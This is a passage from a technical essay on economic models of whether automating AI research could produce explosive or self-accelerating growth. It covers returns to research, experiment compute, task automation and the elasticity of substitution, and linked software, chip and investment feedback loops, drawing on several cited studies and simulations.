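This is the original loop, which blows up if r is above 1. The cap has disappeared because no input stays fixed.

The computing power needed per experiment might instead fall more slowly than software improves. If the number of experiments, N, grows as A^κ, with κ between 0 and 1, and σ is below 1, labour eventually becomes abundant and effort grows in line with N. The growth exponent is then 1 + κλ − β in the long run, and a blow-up requires κr to be above 1. If κ is 0.5, for example, r has to be above 2. If κ is 0, the number of experiments never grows, and the cap returns.

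In Whitfill and Wu's second version, κ is 0. More efficient training reduces the computing power a given experiment needs, but a company also uses it to improve its main model. If an experiment is informative only when it uses, say, 1% of the computing power of the main training run, a company with a fixed stock of chips can always run the same number of experiments.

Davidson answers first that researchers might learn to draw conclusions from experiments that are an ever smaller fraction of the size of a main run. Second, training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips over the ten years before 2025, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell. If the number of these experiments strictly limited algorithmic progress, that progress should have slowed, and Davidson sees no sign that it did.

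The historical argument is strong against a σ near zero, because in that case no number of additional researchers could have compensated for having fewer experiments. The argument is weaker against a σ of 0.7 or 0.8, because the research workforce grew quickly over the same years and could have offset part of the loss.

### Whether past progress depended on growing hardware

A separate objection is that some training methods help a great deal in large runs and hardly at all in small ones. If most past progress came from such methods, part of what looks like better software was due to growing hardware.

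*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, treated efficiency gains as the same at every scale, since its data showed little sign that innovations had changed how performance improves with computing power. It estimated that language-model training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the sources of this gain by removing innovations one at a time from a small modern language model and measuring how much more computing power it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most innovations each saved less than half the computing power.

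Together, the innovations saved less than the separate results suggested. Multiplying the individual gains would give a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the kind of neural network that was common before 2017, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. Even with published estimates for better data and other changes not tested in the experiments, the total stayed below 100-fold.

The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers, the design behind today's language models, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a lenient accuracy target to 29-fold at a stricter one, which required larger runs. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 arithmetic operations, about the training budget of a typical notable model in 2023, they estimated a 352-fold gain from switching to early Transformers. They attributed another 3.7-fold gain to Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing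 a budget between model size and data. All the innovations they considered gave a combined gain of 3,360-fold. Measured in doublings, these two scale-dependent changes made up 88% of it.

An example in the paper shows how growth in hardware can be mistaken for better software. A company uses one unchanged training method on ever larger stocks of chips. Compared with an LSTM trained with the same amount of compute, its models become 63% more efficient each year, because the LSTM falls further behind as training runs grow. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, they stay exactly twice as efficient, so the growth rate is zero. The rate measured against the LSTM would also fall to zero if the company stopped buying chips.

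The result has wide error margins. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), so the figures for 2023 rest on a long extrapolation. A small error in the slope would change them a lot. Better tuning of the LSTMs might have narrowed the gap, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and little time on LSTMs. The study does not cover data selection or the newer training methods that teach models to reason.

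Cunningham and colleagues regard the result as conclusive evidence against models that simply multiply software by training compute. They give an extreme alternative in which capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and the software level, A. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability tenfold, but raising it further has no effect until T grows. Under this model, the feedback loop on fixed hardware would stall however fast AI researchers produced new algorithms.

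They also offer an explanation that is more favorable to the loop. Companies may have developed methods that work best at large scale because they expected to keep getting more chips. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have a strong reason to look for methods that use it better, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Past progress would then be a poor guide to what they could find.

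Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale-dependent methods count against a software explosion but thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months. Hardware grows little in that time, so comparing a new method with the last one produces little of the spurious growth in Gundlach's example. This reply depends on a guess about how companies measure progress. It also applies less to the public estimates of r, many of which use records that cover a decade of hardware growth.

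A leading company that stopped buying chips would at least start from a good position, because it would keep the large training budget it already had and all the methods that work well at that size. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that when progress depends on scale, capability at a fixed training budget can improve much more if that budget is large than if it is small.

### What small experiments have found

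*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) covers data selection, which Gundlach and colleagues had left out. Patel and Han combined public training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from each of those years. They trained models using up to 10^19 arithmetic operations, less than a thousandth of the 2023 budget in Gundlach's estimate. At that size, better data cut the computing power needed for a given score 12-fold, and better methods cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, efficiency nearly doubled every year without larger training runs. The scores came from fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests, so the result may not extend to harder tasks.

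At the largest scales, growth in hardware seems to have mattered more than better methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most of the advance of leading models to a nearly 5,000-fold increase in training compute. It attributes only a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency to methods that developers share. Yet the computing power needed for a given capability differed by a factor of up to 61 between developers. The study concludes that better methods have mainly made existing capabilities available in smaller and cheaper models. This would still help a software loop, because the same chips could run more AI researchers and more experiments of a given quality, but it would do less to improve the best AI researcher.

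A company with few chips has recently made a large gain of this kind. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that its training method matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about 50 times less computing. The run cost about $0.5 million. Magic then scaled up another tenfold and outperformed every open base model on tests of text prediction. But the cost relevant to κ is the total for all the experiments that led to the method, and the $0.5 million covers only one run.

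Small experiments could have revealed the advantage of only one of the two main innovations that Gundlach and colleagues studied. The Transformer was already far ahead of the LSTM in very small runs, so such a test would have picked the right design, though it would have understated the benefit. The other innovation was a better rule for dividing a computing budget between model size and data. The earlier rule, which OpenAI researchers published in 2020, worked about as well at the sizes they had tested and fell behind only in larger runs. Later studies traced the mistake partly to the small size of the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might even make small models worse while improving large ones. A company that tested only small models would discard such methods.

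A company could measure κ more directly by ranking the same set of new methods in runs of several sizes and recording the smallest size at which the ranking matches that of its largest runs. If that size kept falling as the company's software improved, κ would be above 0 and informative experiments would need less computing power. If it stayed at a fixed fraction of the largest run, the number of informative experiments would stay fixed too. AI companies already test methods at several sizes before a major training run, but they have not published such a record.

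## Research tasks that still need people

The models so far treat research labour as a single quantity, so in them enough AI researchers could replace any team of people. In practice, AI takes over research one task at a time. A system might write the code for an experiment in minutes but be bad at judging whether the experiment is worth running. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

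### The task model

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Jones and Jones split research into many tasks, all of them necessary. People do each task until a machine can take it over. The elasticity of substitution, σ, now describes how well more of one task can make up for less of another. Aghion and colleagues concentrate on values below 1, where the scarcest tasks limit the result.

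Suppose a project takes a researcher ten weeks, nine for coding and one for choosing what to test. If AI does the coding instantly, the researcher can finish ten projects in the time one used to take. Further improvements in coding achieve nothing, because all the time now goes to choosing what to test. This is the extreme case, σ = 0, where every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions. The economist William Baumol described a similar effect in whole economies in 1967. Industries whose productivity grows quickly, such as farming, tend to take up a shrinking share of the economy, and the slow industries increasingly determine how fast the economy grows.

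σ is probably below 1 for the economy. If it were above 1, people would not be essential, and Aghion and colleagues point out that accumulating more machines would then lead to a blow-up under fairly general conditions, even without further automation. No such blow-up has happened. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) adds some evidence from computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen. But nobody has measured σ for the tasks within AI research.

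In the task model, a one-time rise in the share of automated research tasks temporarily speeds up progress, but it doesn't change the long-run growth rate if ideas get harder to find. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, even a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing exponentially, because they concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. If machines do every task, technology in the model blows up.

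### How far AI labour can raise research effort

Let α be the share of research tasks that AI can do, H the amount of human labour and M the amount of AI labour, counted in human researchers. If the company spreads its AI labour evenly over the automated tasks, each gets M/α, and each human task gets H/(1 − α). The constant-elasticity function from the previous section then gives a research effort of

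F = [α(M/α)^ρ + (1 − α)(H/(1 − α))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where ρ = 1 − 1/σ. As before, if σ is below 1, the term for the abundant input approaches zero as AI labour grows without limit. The highest possible effort is therefore

(1 − α)^(1/ρ) × H/(1 − α) = H × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

GATE, Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the economy, uses a σ of 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, people can spend twice as much time on each of the others, which doubles the company's research effort. At this σ, abundant AI output also makes up for part of the shortage of human work, which roughly triples the doubled effort. The cap is therefore about six times what the human staff could achieve alone.

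The next table gives research effort as a multiple of what the human staff could achieve alone, again with σ at 0.61.

| AI labour, as a multiple of human labour | 50% of tasks automated | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 367 | 134,000 |

In the first row, automating more than 90% of tasks hardly helps, because the company has only 11 units of labour in total and can't get more than 11 units of effort from them, however it divides them. In the first column, AI labour beyond the first tenfold hardly helps either, because people can't keep up with their half of the work.

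If α stays fixed, effort has an upper limit, so the software level can't blow up. It grows more slowly than exponentially as long as ideas get harder to find. But the limit rises steeply as α approaches 100%. Going from 50% to 90% raises it 62-fold, and going from 90% to 99% raises it another 367-fold. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) makes the same point about the economy, where automating the last tasks is worth far more than automating earlier ones. That is one reason it considers slow automation unlikely to prevent explosive growth. If α keeps getting closer to 100%, the limit grows without bound, even if α never reaches 100%.

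All these figures depend on σ. At 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use, the cap is only 2.7 with half the tasks automated and 27 with 90% automated.

### How fast machines have taken over tasks

To measure how quickly automation has spread, Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in several US industries and estimate, decade by decade, how far machines had taken over each one. By this measure, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks people still did, and 4.2% in computer and electronics manufacturing.

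They then estimated that private business would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity if machines had kept improving at their historical pace but had not taken on any new tasks after 1950. Better machines for the old tasks would soon have made little difference, because people would still have been doing everything else at much the same speed.

The 87% figure is sensitive to its assumptions. It drops to 57% if σ is 0.1 and exceeds 100% if σ is 0.5, meaning productivity would have fallen without new automation. If ChatGPT overstated the automation rate by a factor of two, the calculation no longer shows that machines in private business improved much faster than people did.

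Jones and Tonetti also simulate a future in which automation produces more ideas and ideas produce more automation. If machines everywhere keep improving as they have in private business, US growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is just 13% above its old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In a talk in May 2026, Jones presented a newer version of the fast scenario in which growth reaches 13% by 2040.

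Whether the simulated economy blows up depends on Φ, a measure of total feedback that plays much the same part as the returns to research, r. Φ is about 0.95 in the slow scenario and 2.06 in the fast one. At 0.95, growth approaches 19% a year, but very slowly. In the slow scenario, growth looks the same for about 75 years whether people always keep a few per cent of the tasks or machines eventually do everything.

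Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that past automation rates are a poor guide because AI, unlike earlier machines, can carry what it learns from one task to another. It argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labour, and predicts that general-purpose robots will bring this about around 2030. That date is speculative, but the objection is stronger for AI research, which needs hardly any robots. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work likely to need people for decades include caring for a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building, but AI companies don't need machines that can do either to automate their research.

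Automation seems much faster in Anthropic's figures. The share of its research that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months. The remaining share therefore shrank at a continuously compounded rate of about 70% a year, some 40 times the rate in private business. But people were still supervising, and the AI systems presumably took on the easier work first.

### Two conditions for acceleration

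In October 2026, Tadepalli applied the task model to AI research itself, with a fixed human staff and a fixed stock of chips for running AI researchers. A higher software level improves efficiency, so the same chips supply more AI labour on tasks AI can already do. It also improves capability, so AI can do a larger share of the tasks. Getting better at a task AI already does counts as efficiency.

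Suppose each 1% rise in the software level A raises AI labour by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that need people by μ%. The cap on research effort then rises by μ/(1 − σ)%. In the long run, effort keeps pace with the slower of the two, AI labour or the cap. Writing m for the smaller of η and μ/(1 − σ), the equation becomes

dA/dt = kA^(1+λm−β)

It blows up only if λm is greater than β, which requires both of the following:

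- Efficiency condition: λη > β
- Capability condition: λμ > (1 − σ)β

If η is 1, the efficiency condition is the familiar requirement that r exceed 1.

Let λ and β both be 1, and σ 0.61. If η is 1.2 but μ is only 0.2, AI labour grows fast enough, but the cap rises by only 0.51% for each 1% rise in software. The growth exponent is then 0.51, and growth slows because the company has to wait for work that only people can do. If instead η is 0.8 and μ is 1, the cap rises quickly but there is too little AI labour to use it, and the exponent is 0.8. Raising μ to 10 would not change the exponent, because the company would only spread the same AI workers over more tasks.

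Tadepalli's equation can blow up even though people always keep some of the work. In the exponential case that Aghion and colleagues describe, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. In Tadepalli's equation, AI takes over a constant fraction of them with every doubling of the software level, so automation speeds up as the doublings come faster.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of several research sectors. Bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth in the model if automation advances fast enough. In Tadepalli's notation, "fast enough" means that the human share of tasks shrinks by more than (1 − σ)β/λ per cent for each 1% rise in software. With λ equal to β, the threshold is 0.39% if σ is 0.61 and 0.7% if σ is 0.3. If AI can never do some essential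 tasks, the human share eventually stops shrinking, so the condition fails and the explosion ends.

Companies have a reason to keep automating whichever tasks lag behind. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines improve at a task as they gather data on it. When the tasks are complements, more capital goes to those with little data, and the automated share rises steadily. An AI company would likewise gain most from training its systems on whatever was slowing its research. But it may not know how to train them on tasks where good answers are hard to recognise, such as choosing a research direction.

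### Measuring efficiency and capability

For efficiency, Tadepalli uses the estimate of 1.07 from the section on returns to research. A value above 1 meets the condition.

Capability is harder to measure because there is no public list of the research tasks AI can do. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one, but has published only the totals. Tadepalli therefore uses task length, assuming that AI can do every task that takes a person no longer than its METR time horizon, and none that takes longer. Tadepalli also assumes that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of working hours spent on tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k). With the central estimate of k, 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human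 work.

The calculation for the capability condition has four steps, with all growth rates continuously compounded:

1. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 193% a year. Tadepalli credits 46% of this growth to software and the rest to larger training runs, so software alone accounts for 89% a year.
2. Multiplying by 1.31 gives the rate at which the human share of the work shrinks, 116% a year. Just under a third of it is left after one year.
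3. Dividing by 1 − σ, or 0.39, gives the growth rate of the cap on research effort, almost 300% a year.
4. Dividing by the growth rate of research staff, 86% a year, gives 3.45.

Both conditions hold at these central values, though the efficiency condition only barely holds. Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing the inputs at random from ranges based on published estimates.

| Result | Share of simulations |
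|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

The 95% range for the capability result is 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency is the lower of the two results in 80% of the simulations and is also the main source of uncertainty. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress meet both conditions, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

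The 49% depends on the ranges and weights chosen for the inputs, and Tadepalli stresses that it is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration. For example, the simulations treat every σ from 0 to 0.83 as equally likely because nobody has measured it. The central figure for efficiency progress is an average of four estimates, with half the weight on the fall in computing needed to run models at a fixed score. Weighting all four equally would lower the central efficiency result from 1.07 to 0.92, where the condition fails. Leaving out the lowest estimate, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, would raise the result to about 1.26. All three choices are defensible.

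Tadepalli suggests that governments wanting to slow leading AI companies should limit efficiency progress first, because in the model, cutting the central value for efficiency by about 6% would rule out an explosion. But the 95% range for efficiency runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so a government would have little idea how large a cut it needed.

The capability result depends less on σ than the debate about weak links might suggest. With Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, it falls from 3.45 to 1.9, which still meets the condition. The speed of automation differs more, at 1.7% a year in Jones and Tonetti's data for private business and 116% in Tadepalli's calculation for AI research.

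### How reliable is the capability estimate?

The 116% figure depends on very few long tasks. Tadepalli estimated k from the 15 tasks in METR's collection that took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. METR lists 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but has timed people successfully on only five of them. Including all tasks above one hour lowers k from 1.31 to 0.52, so the data don't follow a single Pareto curve even over the range they cover. Changing k to 0.52 alone, or σ to 0 alone, gives a capability result of about 1.4. Making both changes gives 0.5, and the condition fails.

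METR also chose these tasks to test AI systems, not to represent researchers' everyday work. Tadepalli compared them with two other sources. A study of open-source programmers gives a k of 1.87, but METR asked the programmers to submit jobs of at most two hours, which removes much of the tail. A collection of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations gives 1.34, though few of those tasks resemble AI research and the estimate weights tasks differently. The longest task in that collection takes 605 hours, or about 15 working weeks, compared with 18.5 and 10 hours in the other two sources.

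Anthropic's figures allow a rough check of Tadepalli's fitted curve. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours in March 2026. On the curve, 16 hours puts 88% of the work within reach of AI. Anthropic's figure was 1% at about that time and 26% in August. The measures differ, since a time horizon requires only a 50% success rate and companies take time to reorganise their work. A wrong level also need not matter, because Tadepalli's method needs only the speed at which the human share shrinks. But the speed differs too. Replacing the estimate from task lengths with the 70% a year from Anthropic's figures, before the adjustment for larger training runs, gives a capability result of about 1 instead of 3.45. Two data points from one company are too few to be conclusive, and automation may speed up after a slow start. But they suggest that capability could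 be as close to the threshold as efficiency is.

A task's length is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty. An experienced researcher may need only an hour to choose between two research directions, so under Tadepalli's rule that choice would have been automated long ago. METR says that its tasks differ from real work because they are scored automatically, have a clearly defined scope and need little outside context. If the remaining human tasks are hard because they differ from METR's tasks in these ways, a longer time horizon won't necessarily help with them. Although time horizons had grown quickly, OpenAI's agents still did very little high-level planning in August, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful in November.

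If 5% of the tasks stayed with people for good, the equation could not blow up, but research effort could still rise far above what the staff could achieve alone. It could reach about 2,200 times that level if σ is 0.61, or 72 times if σ is 0.3. Even the lower figure would allow a very large burst of progress.

The model also leaves out experimental computing power, which Tadepalli acknowledges as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. The top of Tadepalli's range for growth in research inputs, 115% a year, partly corrects for this by counting computing power for experiments as well as staff. At that rate, the efficiency result falls to 0.8 and the capability result to 2.6. A full correction would also include the previous section's condition on the number of useful experiments, that κr exceed 1.

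Some of the omissions make acceleration look less likely than it may be. If an AI system chose research directions better than any person, Tadepalli's model would treat it as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary researchers doing that task. Superhuman judgment of this kind is often central to forecasts of an explosion. The model also assumes that research is never fully automated. If AI took over the last human task, the capability condition would no longer apply, and whether progress accelerated would depend on the returns to research and the supply of experiments.

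## Software, chips and investment as linked loops

Most of the models so far keep the stock of chips fixed, but AI can help design better chips, and revenue from AI can buy more of them. A software loop with returns to research below 1 slows down when it runs alone. But if better software speeds up chip research, and better chips speed up software research, the two loops together can accelerate even though each would slow down by itself.

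### Two loops that help each other

Let S be the software level and H the quality of chips, measured as computing power per dollar. (Models with several sectors usually keep the letter A for technology in the rest of the economy.) In a simple model, their growth rates are

g_S = aS^(−β_S) H^u

g_H = bH^(−β_H) S^v

The constants a and b set the pace. β_S and β_H are the difficulty parameters, minus any boost that a sector's progress gives its own research. The exponents u and v measure the spillovers between sectors. If chips get 1% better, software growth speeds up by u%, because the same budget pays for more AI researchers and more experiments. If software gets 1% better, chip growth speeds up by v%, because chip designers have more AI labour to work with.

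Progress in chips pushes software growth up, and progress in software pushes it down, because the remaining ideas are harder. On balance, g_S changes at a proportional rate of u × g_H − β_S × g_S. It therefore rises only if the ratio g_H/g_S is above β_S/u. By the same reasoning, g_H rises only if this ratio is below v/β_H. Both growth rates can rise together only if there is room between the two limits, which requires

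β_S × β_H < u × v

Blow-up requires the product of the difficulty parameters to be smaller than the product of the spillovers. When this holds, the ratio of the chip growth rate to the software growth rate, g_H/g_S, moves towards a fixed value between the limits. Once the ratio settles, each growth rate increases at a speed proportional to its own square, so software and chip quality blow up at the same time.

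Suppose both difficulty parameters are 0.5, both spillovers are 0.6, and software and chips both start out growing at 50% a year. The product of the spillovers, 0.36, is greater than the product of the difficulty parameters, 0.25, so the condition holds. Both growth rates reach 100% after ten years, and the blow-up comes after 20. If the spillovers are 0.4 instead, their product is 0.16, which is less than 0.25, and both growth rates fall to 33% after ten years and 25% after 20. Even these weaker spillovers slow the decline considerably, because without any the growth rates would fall to 14% in the first ten years.

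A strong spillover can make up for a weak one. With spillovers of 0.9 and 0.3, the product is 0.27, and the condition just holds. But if software grows at 50% a year and chips at the matching 29%, the blow-up is still 140 years away. If one spillover is zero, no value of the other is enough, just as a chain of chemical catalysts can't blow up unless it forms a cycle.

### The spectral radius

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, published in May 2026, Davidson and colleagues derive a condition for any number of linked sectors. It uses a square table of numbers, the feedback matrix. In the form that Cunningham and colleagues give, each entry is the percentage by which the yearly gain in one quantity rises when the level of another rises by 1%. The matrix for the example with spillovers of 0.6 is:

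| | Software 1% better | Chips 1% better |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in software | +0.5% | +0.6% |
| Yearly gain in chip quality | +0.6% | +0.5% |

If software and chips both improve by 1%, the yearly gain in each rises by 1.1%. This factor of 1.1 is the spectral radius of the matrix. It corresponds to the growth exponent p in the one-quantity model, where the matrix has a single entry.

When the spillovers differ, equal improvements no longer raise the gains equally, so one first has to find the mix that keeps its proportions. With spillovers of 0.9 and 0.3, this mix is a 1.73% improvement in software for every 1% in chips. The yearly gains then rise by 1.77% and 1.02%, which is 1.02 times the original mix, so the spectral radius is 1.02. (If a difficulty parameter exceeds 1, the matrix has a negative entry, and the test uses its largest eigenvalue, which is the same number in the ordinary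 case.)

With human staff and all other outside inputs fixed, there are three regimes:

- Below 1, growth rates eventually fall towards zero, although the levels can keep rising without limit.
- At exactly 1, growth is exponential if every sector helps every other, directly or indirectly.
- Above 1, at least some of the quantities blow up.

The middle case has an exception. Suppose chips improve exponentially at a constant rate, independently of software, and software ideas don't get harder to find. The growth rate of software then rises exponentially, so software grows double-exponentially. The spectral radius is still 1, and software stays finite at every date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord criticises the usual models for failing to distinguish this kind of growth from blow-up. Linked sectors are another way to get double-exponential growth, but the balance is just as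 delicate as in the single-quantity model, because there would be a blow-up if software sped up chip progress even slightly.

### Output that buys hardware

Investment can create a feedback loop, as chip research can. Machines produce output, people invest part of it in more machines, and some of those machines do research that raises output further.

Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, gives the condition for an economy with two growing quantities, capital K and technology A. Suppose that 1% more capital raises output by α%, 1% better technology raises output by u%, and 1% more capital raises the yearly gain in technology by v%. If β is the difficulty parameter for ideas, the economy blows up when

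u × v > (1 − α) × β

This is the two-sector condition again. Capital has its own diminishing returns, measured by 1 − α, because a 1% larger stock of machines produces less than 1% more output. In the note's example, α, v and β are all 0.5, so the economy blows up if u is above 0.5.

The note corrects a mistake in the 2019 paper by Aghion, Jones and Jones. The economist Phil Trammell had found the error and supplied a valid proof. Jones suspected that a simpler proof existed, and in December 2025 he asked ChatGPT 5.2 Pro for one. The model's proof replaces K with K^(1−α) and A with A^β, which removes each quantity's diminishing returns from its own equation. It then shows that the growth of the new version of A per unit of time is eventually at least proportional to a power of its current level. In the example above, with u equal to 1, the exponent is 1.5. The exponent is above 1 exactly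 when the condition holds, and Osgood's criterion then gives a finite blow-up time.

Capital also wears out. If a company's chips lose 20% of their value every year, it has to invest that much to keep its stock constant. Jones finds that wear doesn't change the threshold, because it removes a fixed percentage of capital each year, while the percentage that investment adds rises without limit as the economy approaches a blow-up. Wear can delay the blow-up, because the stock of machines grows more slowly at first and may even shrink. The stock can't shrink to nothing, since technology in the model never gets worse and always supports some investment.

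The investment loop can also run within one company. Cunningham and colleagues note that "output" in their equations can mean the revenue of a single AI firm. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more training compute, which produces better models, even if software never improves. Leaving data aside, this loop accelerates by itself if 1% more training compute brings in more than 1% more revenue.

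The growth rates in their paper suggest that it doesn't. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled every year, while training compute has grown four- to fivefold. Even if the extra compute caused all the revenue growth, 1% more compute would have brought in only 0.7–0.8% more revenue. This comparison is crude, partly because the compute figure covers the years since 2010 and the revenue figure is much more recent. Investors also pay for most of what the companies spend, so budgets depend more on expectations than on sales. A company can therefore run this loop faster than its revenue allows while investors stay confident, but it may have to stop if they lose confidence.

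In the economy as a whole, the link from AI to output is still weak. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise output by 0.8% over the next three. Economists disagree widely about the longer-term effects. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts Daron Acemoglu's view that AI will add less than 2% to US output over ten years with forecasts of world growth above 30% a year. In GATE, the Epoch AI model from the previous section, growth surges more easily than expected and supports much larger investment in AI.

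### How much automation would be enough

Davidson and colleagues combine all these loops. In their model, AI labour is the number of chips multiplied by chip quality and by the software level. AI does a share of the tasks in each of four sectors: software research (f_S), chip research (f_H), research in the rest of the economy (f_A), and the production of goods and services (f_Y). The number of human workers does not depend on these loops.

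Suppose AI labour rises by 1%. In software research, AI does a share f_S of the tasks, so total research effort rises by f_S%. This eventually raises the software level by f_S × r_S%, where r_S measures the returns to software research. Chip quality likewise rises by f_H × r_H%, where f_H and r_H are the same quantities for chip research. Both increases add directly to AI labour.

The other two sectors add to it through investment. More AI labour in production raises output by f_Y% once companies have expanded their buildings and machinery to match, and the extra output pays for f_Y% more chips. Technology in the rest of the economy rises by f_A × r_A%, which raises output by f_A × r_A/(1 − α)%, where 1 − α is here labour's share of output. Output rises by more than technology because companies also invest in more buildings and machinery.

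If these four contributions add up to more than 1%, the next round starts with a larger increase than the last one. The condition for a blow-up is therefore

f_Y + f_S r_S + f_H r_H + f_A r_A/(1 − α) > 1

Without the software and chip terms, this is the condition in Jones's note in another form.

Davidson and his co-authors set r_S at 1, r_H at 5 and r_A at 0.32. The last two figures come from Bloom and colleagues' estimates for computer chips and the whole US economy. With labour's share at two thirds, the sum is about 7.5 if AI does everything. The thresholds follow by division:

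| Where AI does the work | Sum at full automation | Share of tasks AI must do |
|---|---|---|
| All four sectors equally | 7.5 | 13% |
| Chip research only | 5 | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 | About 100% |
| Production of goods and services only | 1 | About 100% |
| Research in the rest of the economy only | 0.5 | Even 100% is not enough |

Chip research accounts for two thirds of the total of 7.5, and investment matters less. If companies kept their spending on chips constant, only the software and chip terms would remain, and the threshold would rise from 13% to just 17%. If instead AI did no chip research, it would have to do 40% of the work in each of the other three sectors.

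In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write that automating a chip research task has about ten times the effect of automating a task in goods production. The formula gives a ratio of five. Ten is roughly the ratio for automating a chip research task compared with a research task in the rest of the economy.

The column also shows that automating 8% of tasks in every sector would double the economy's long-run growth rate, and that another five percentage points would bring the economy to the threshold where the equations blow up. Growth rises this sharply because the multiplier from the section on returns to research grows without limit as the economy approaches the threshold.

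### How soon the equations blow up

Being above the threshold does not determine how soon the blow-up comes. Davidson and colleagues note that an economy just above it may take many decades to get there. In their simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, the blow-up comes within six years when AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in the other sectors.

In that scenario the four terms add up to 1.32. Software research contributes exactly 1, which by itself would give steady exponential growth, so the blow-up depends on the remaining 0.32. Chip research adds 0.25, although AI does only a twentieth of the work there.

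The conclusion that the economy blows up still holds if one of the estimates is moderately wrong. The sum would be 1.12 if r_S were 0.8, or if r_S stayed at 1 and r_H were 1 instead of 5. With both changes, the sum would be 0.92 and the economy would not blow up. The predicted date is more sensitive to such errors, as in the model with one quantity.

The simulation also assumes that automation has already reached these levels and that people never become a bottleneck on the tasks they still do. The column fairly describes the overall result as "a statement about possibility". The 13% threshold is useful for understanding how linked loops reinforce one another, but not for judging how close the world is to a blow-up.

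### Doubts about the chip estimate

The r_H of 5 comes from decades of research by people who also had growing amounts of equipment. In its research note on whether progress will accelerate, Forethought assumes that human thinking accounts for 60% of the inputs to hardware research, which reduces r_H to 3. The threshold for automation in all sectors rises to 18% with an r_H of 3 and to 29% with an r_H of 1.

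Some of the equipment used in chip research was computers. GovAI mentions that better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips, so a weak version of this loop has long existed. If design software had been doing a fifth of the work in chip research, the formula would have implied a blow-up already, yet chips improved at a fairly steady exponential pace. Either the tools did less than a fifth of the work, or the true r_H is lower than 5, or computers replace human designers less easily than they do in the model. A lower r_H is plausible for the same reason that counting only staff can inflate estimates for software.

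The condition above also omits hardware delays. According to GovAI, hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that take years. These delays could matter a great deal over six years, since most of the excess over 1 in the simulation comes from chip research.

New designs spread quickly once production has started. According to Davidson and colleagues, the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, so at any time about half of it is less than seven months old. But this fast turnover depends on chip purchases growing at the same pace. If purchases level off, older chips make up more of the stock, and a better design takes longer to have an effect.

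### Doubts about substitution

The low threshold depends heavily on the calibrated model's assumption that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1. At that elasticity, if AI does 13% of the tasks, 1% more AI labour raises effort by 0.13%, however much AI labour there already is.

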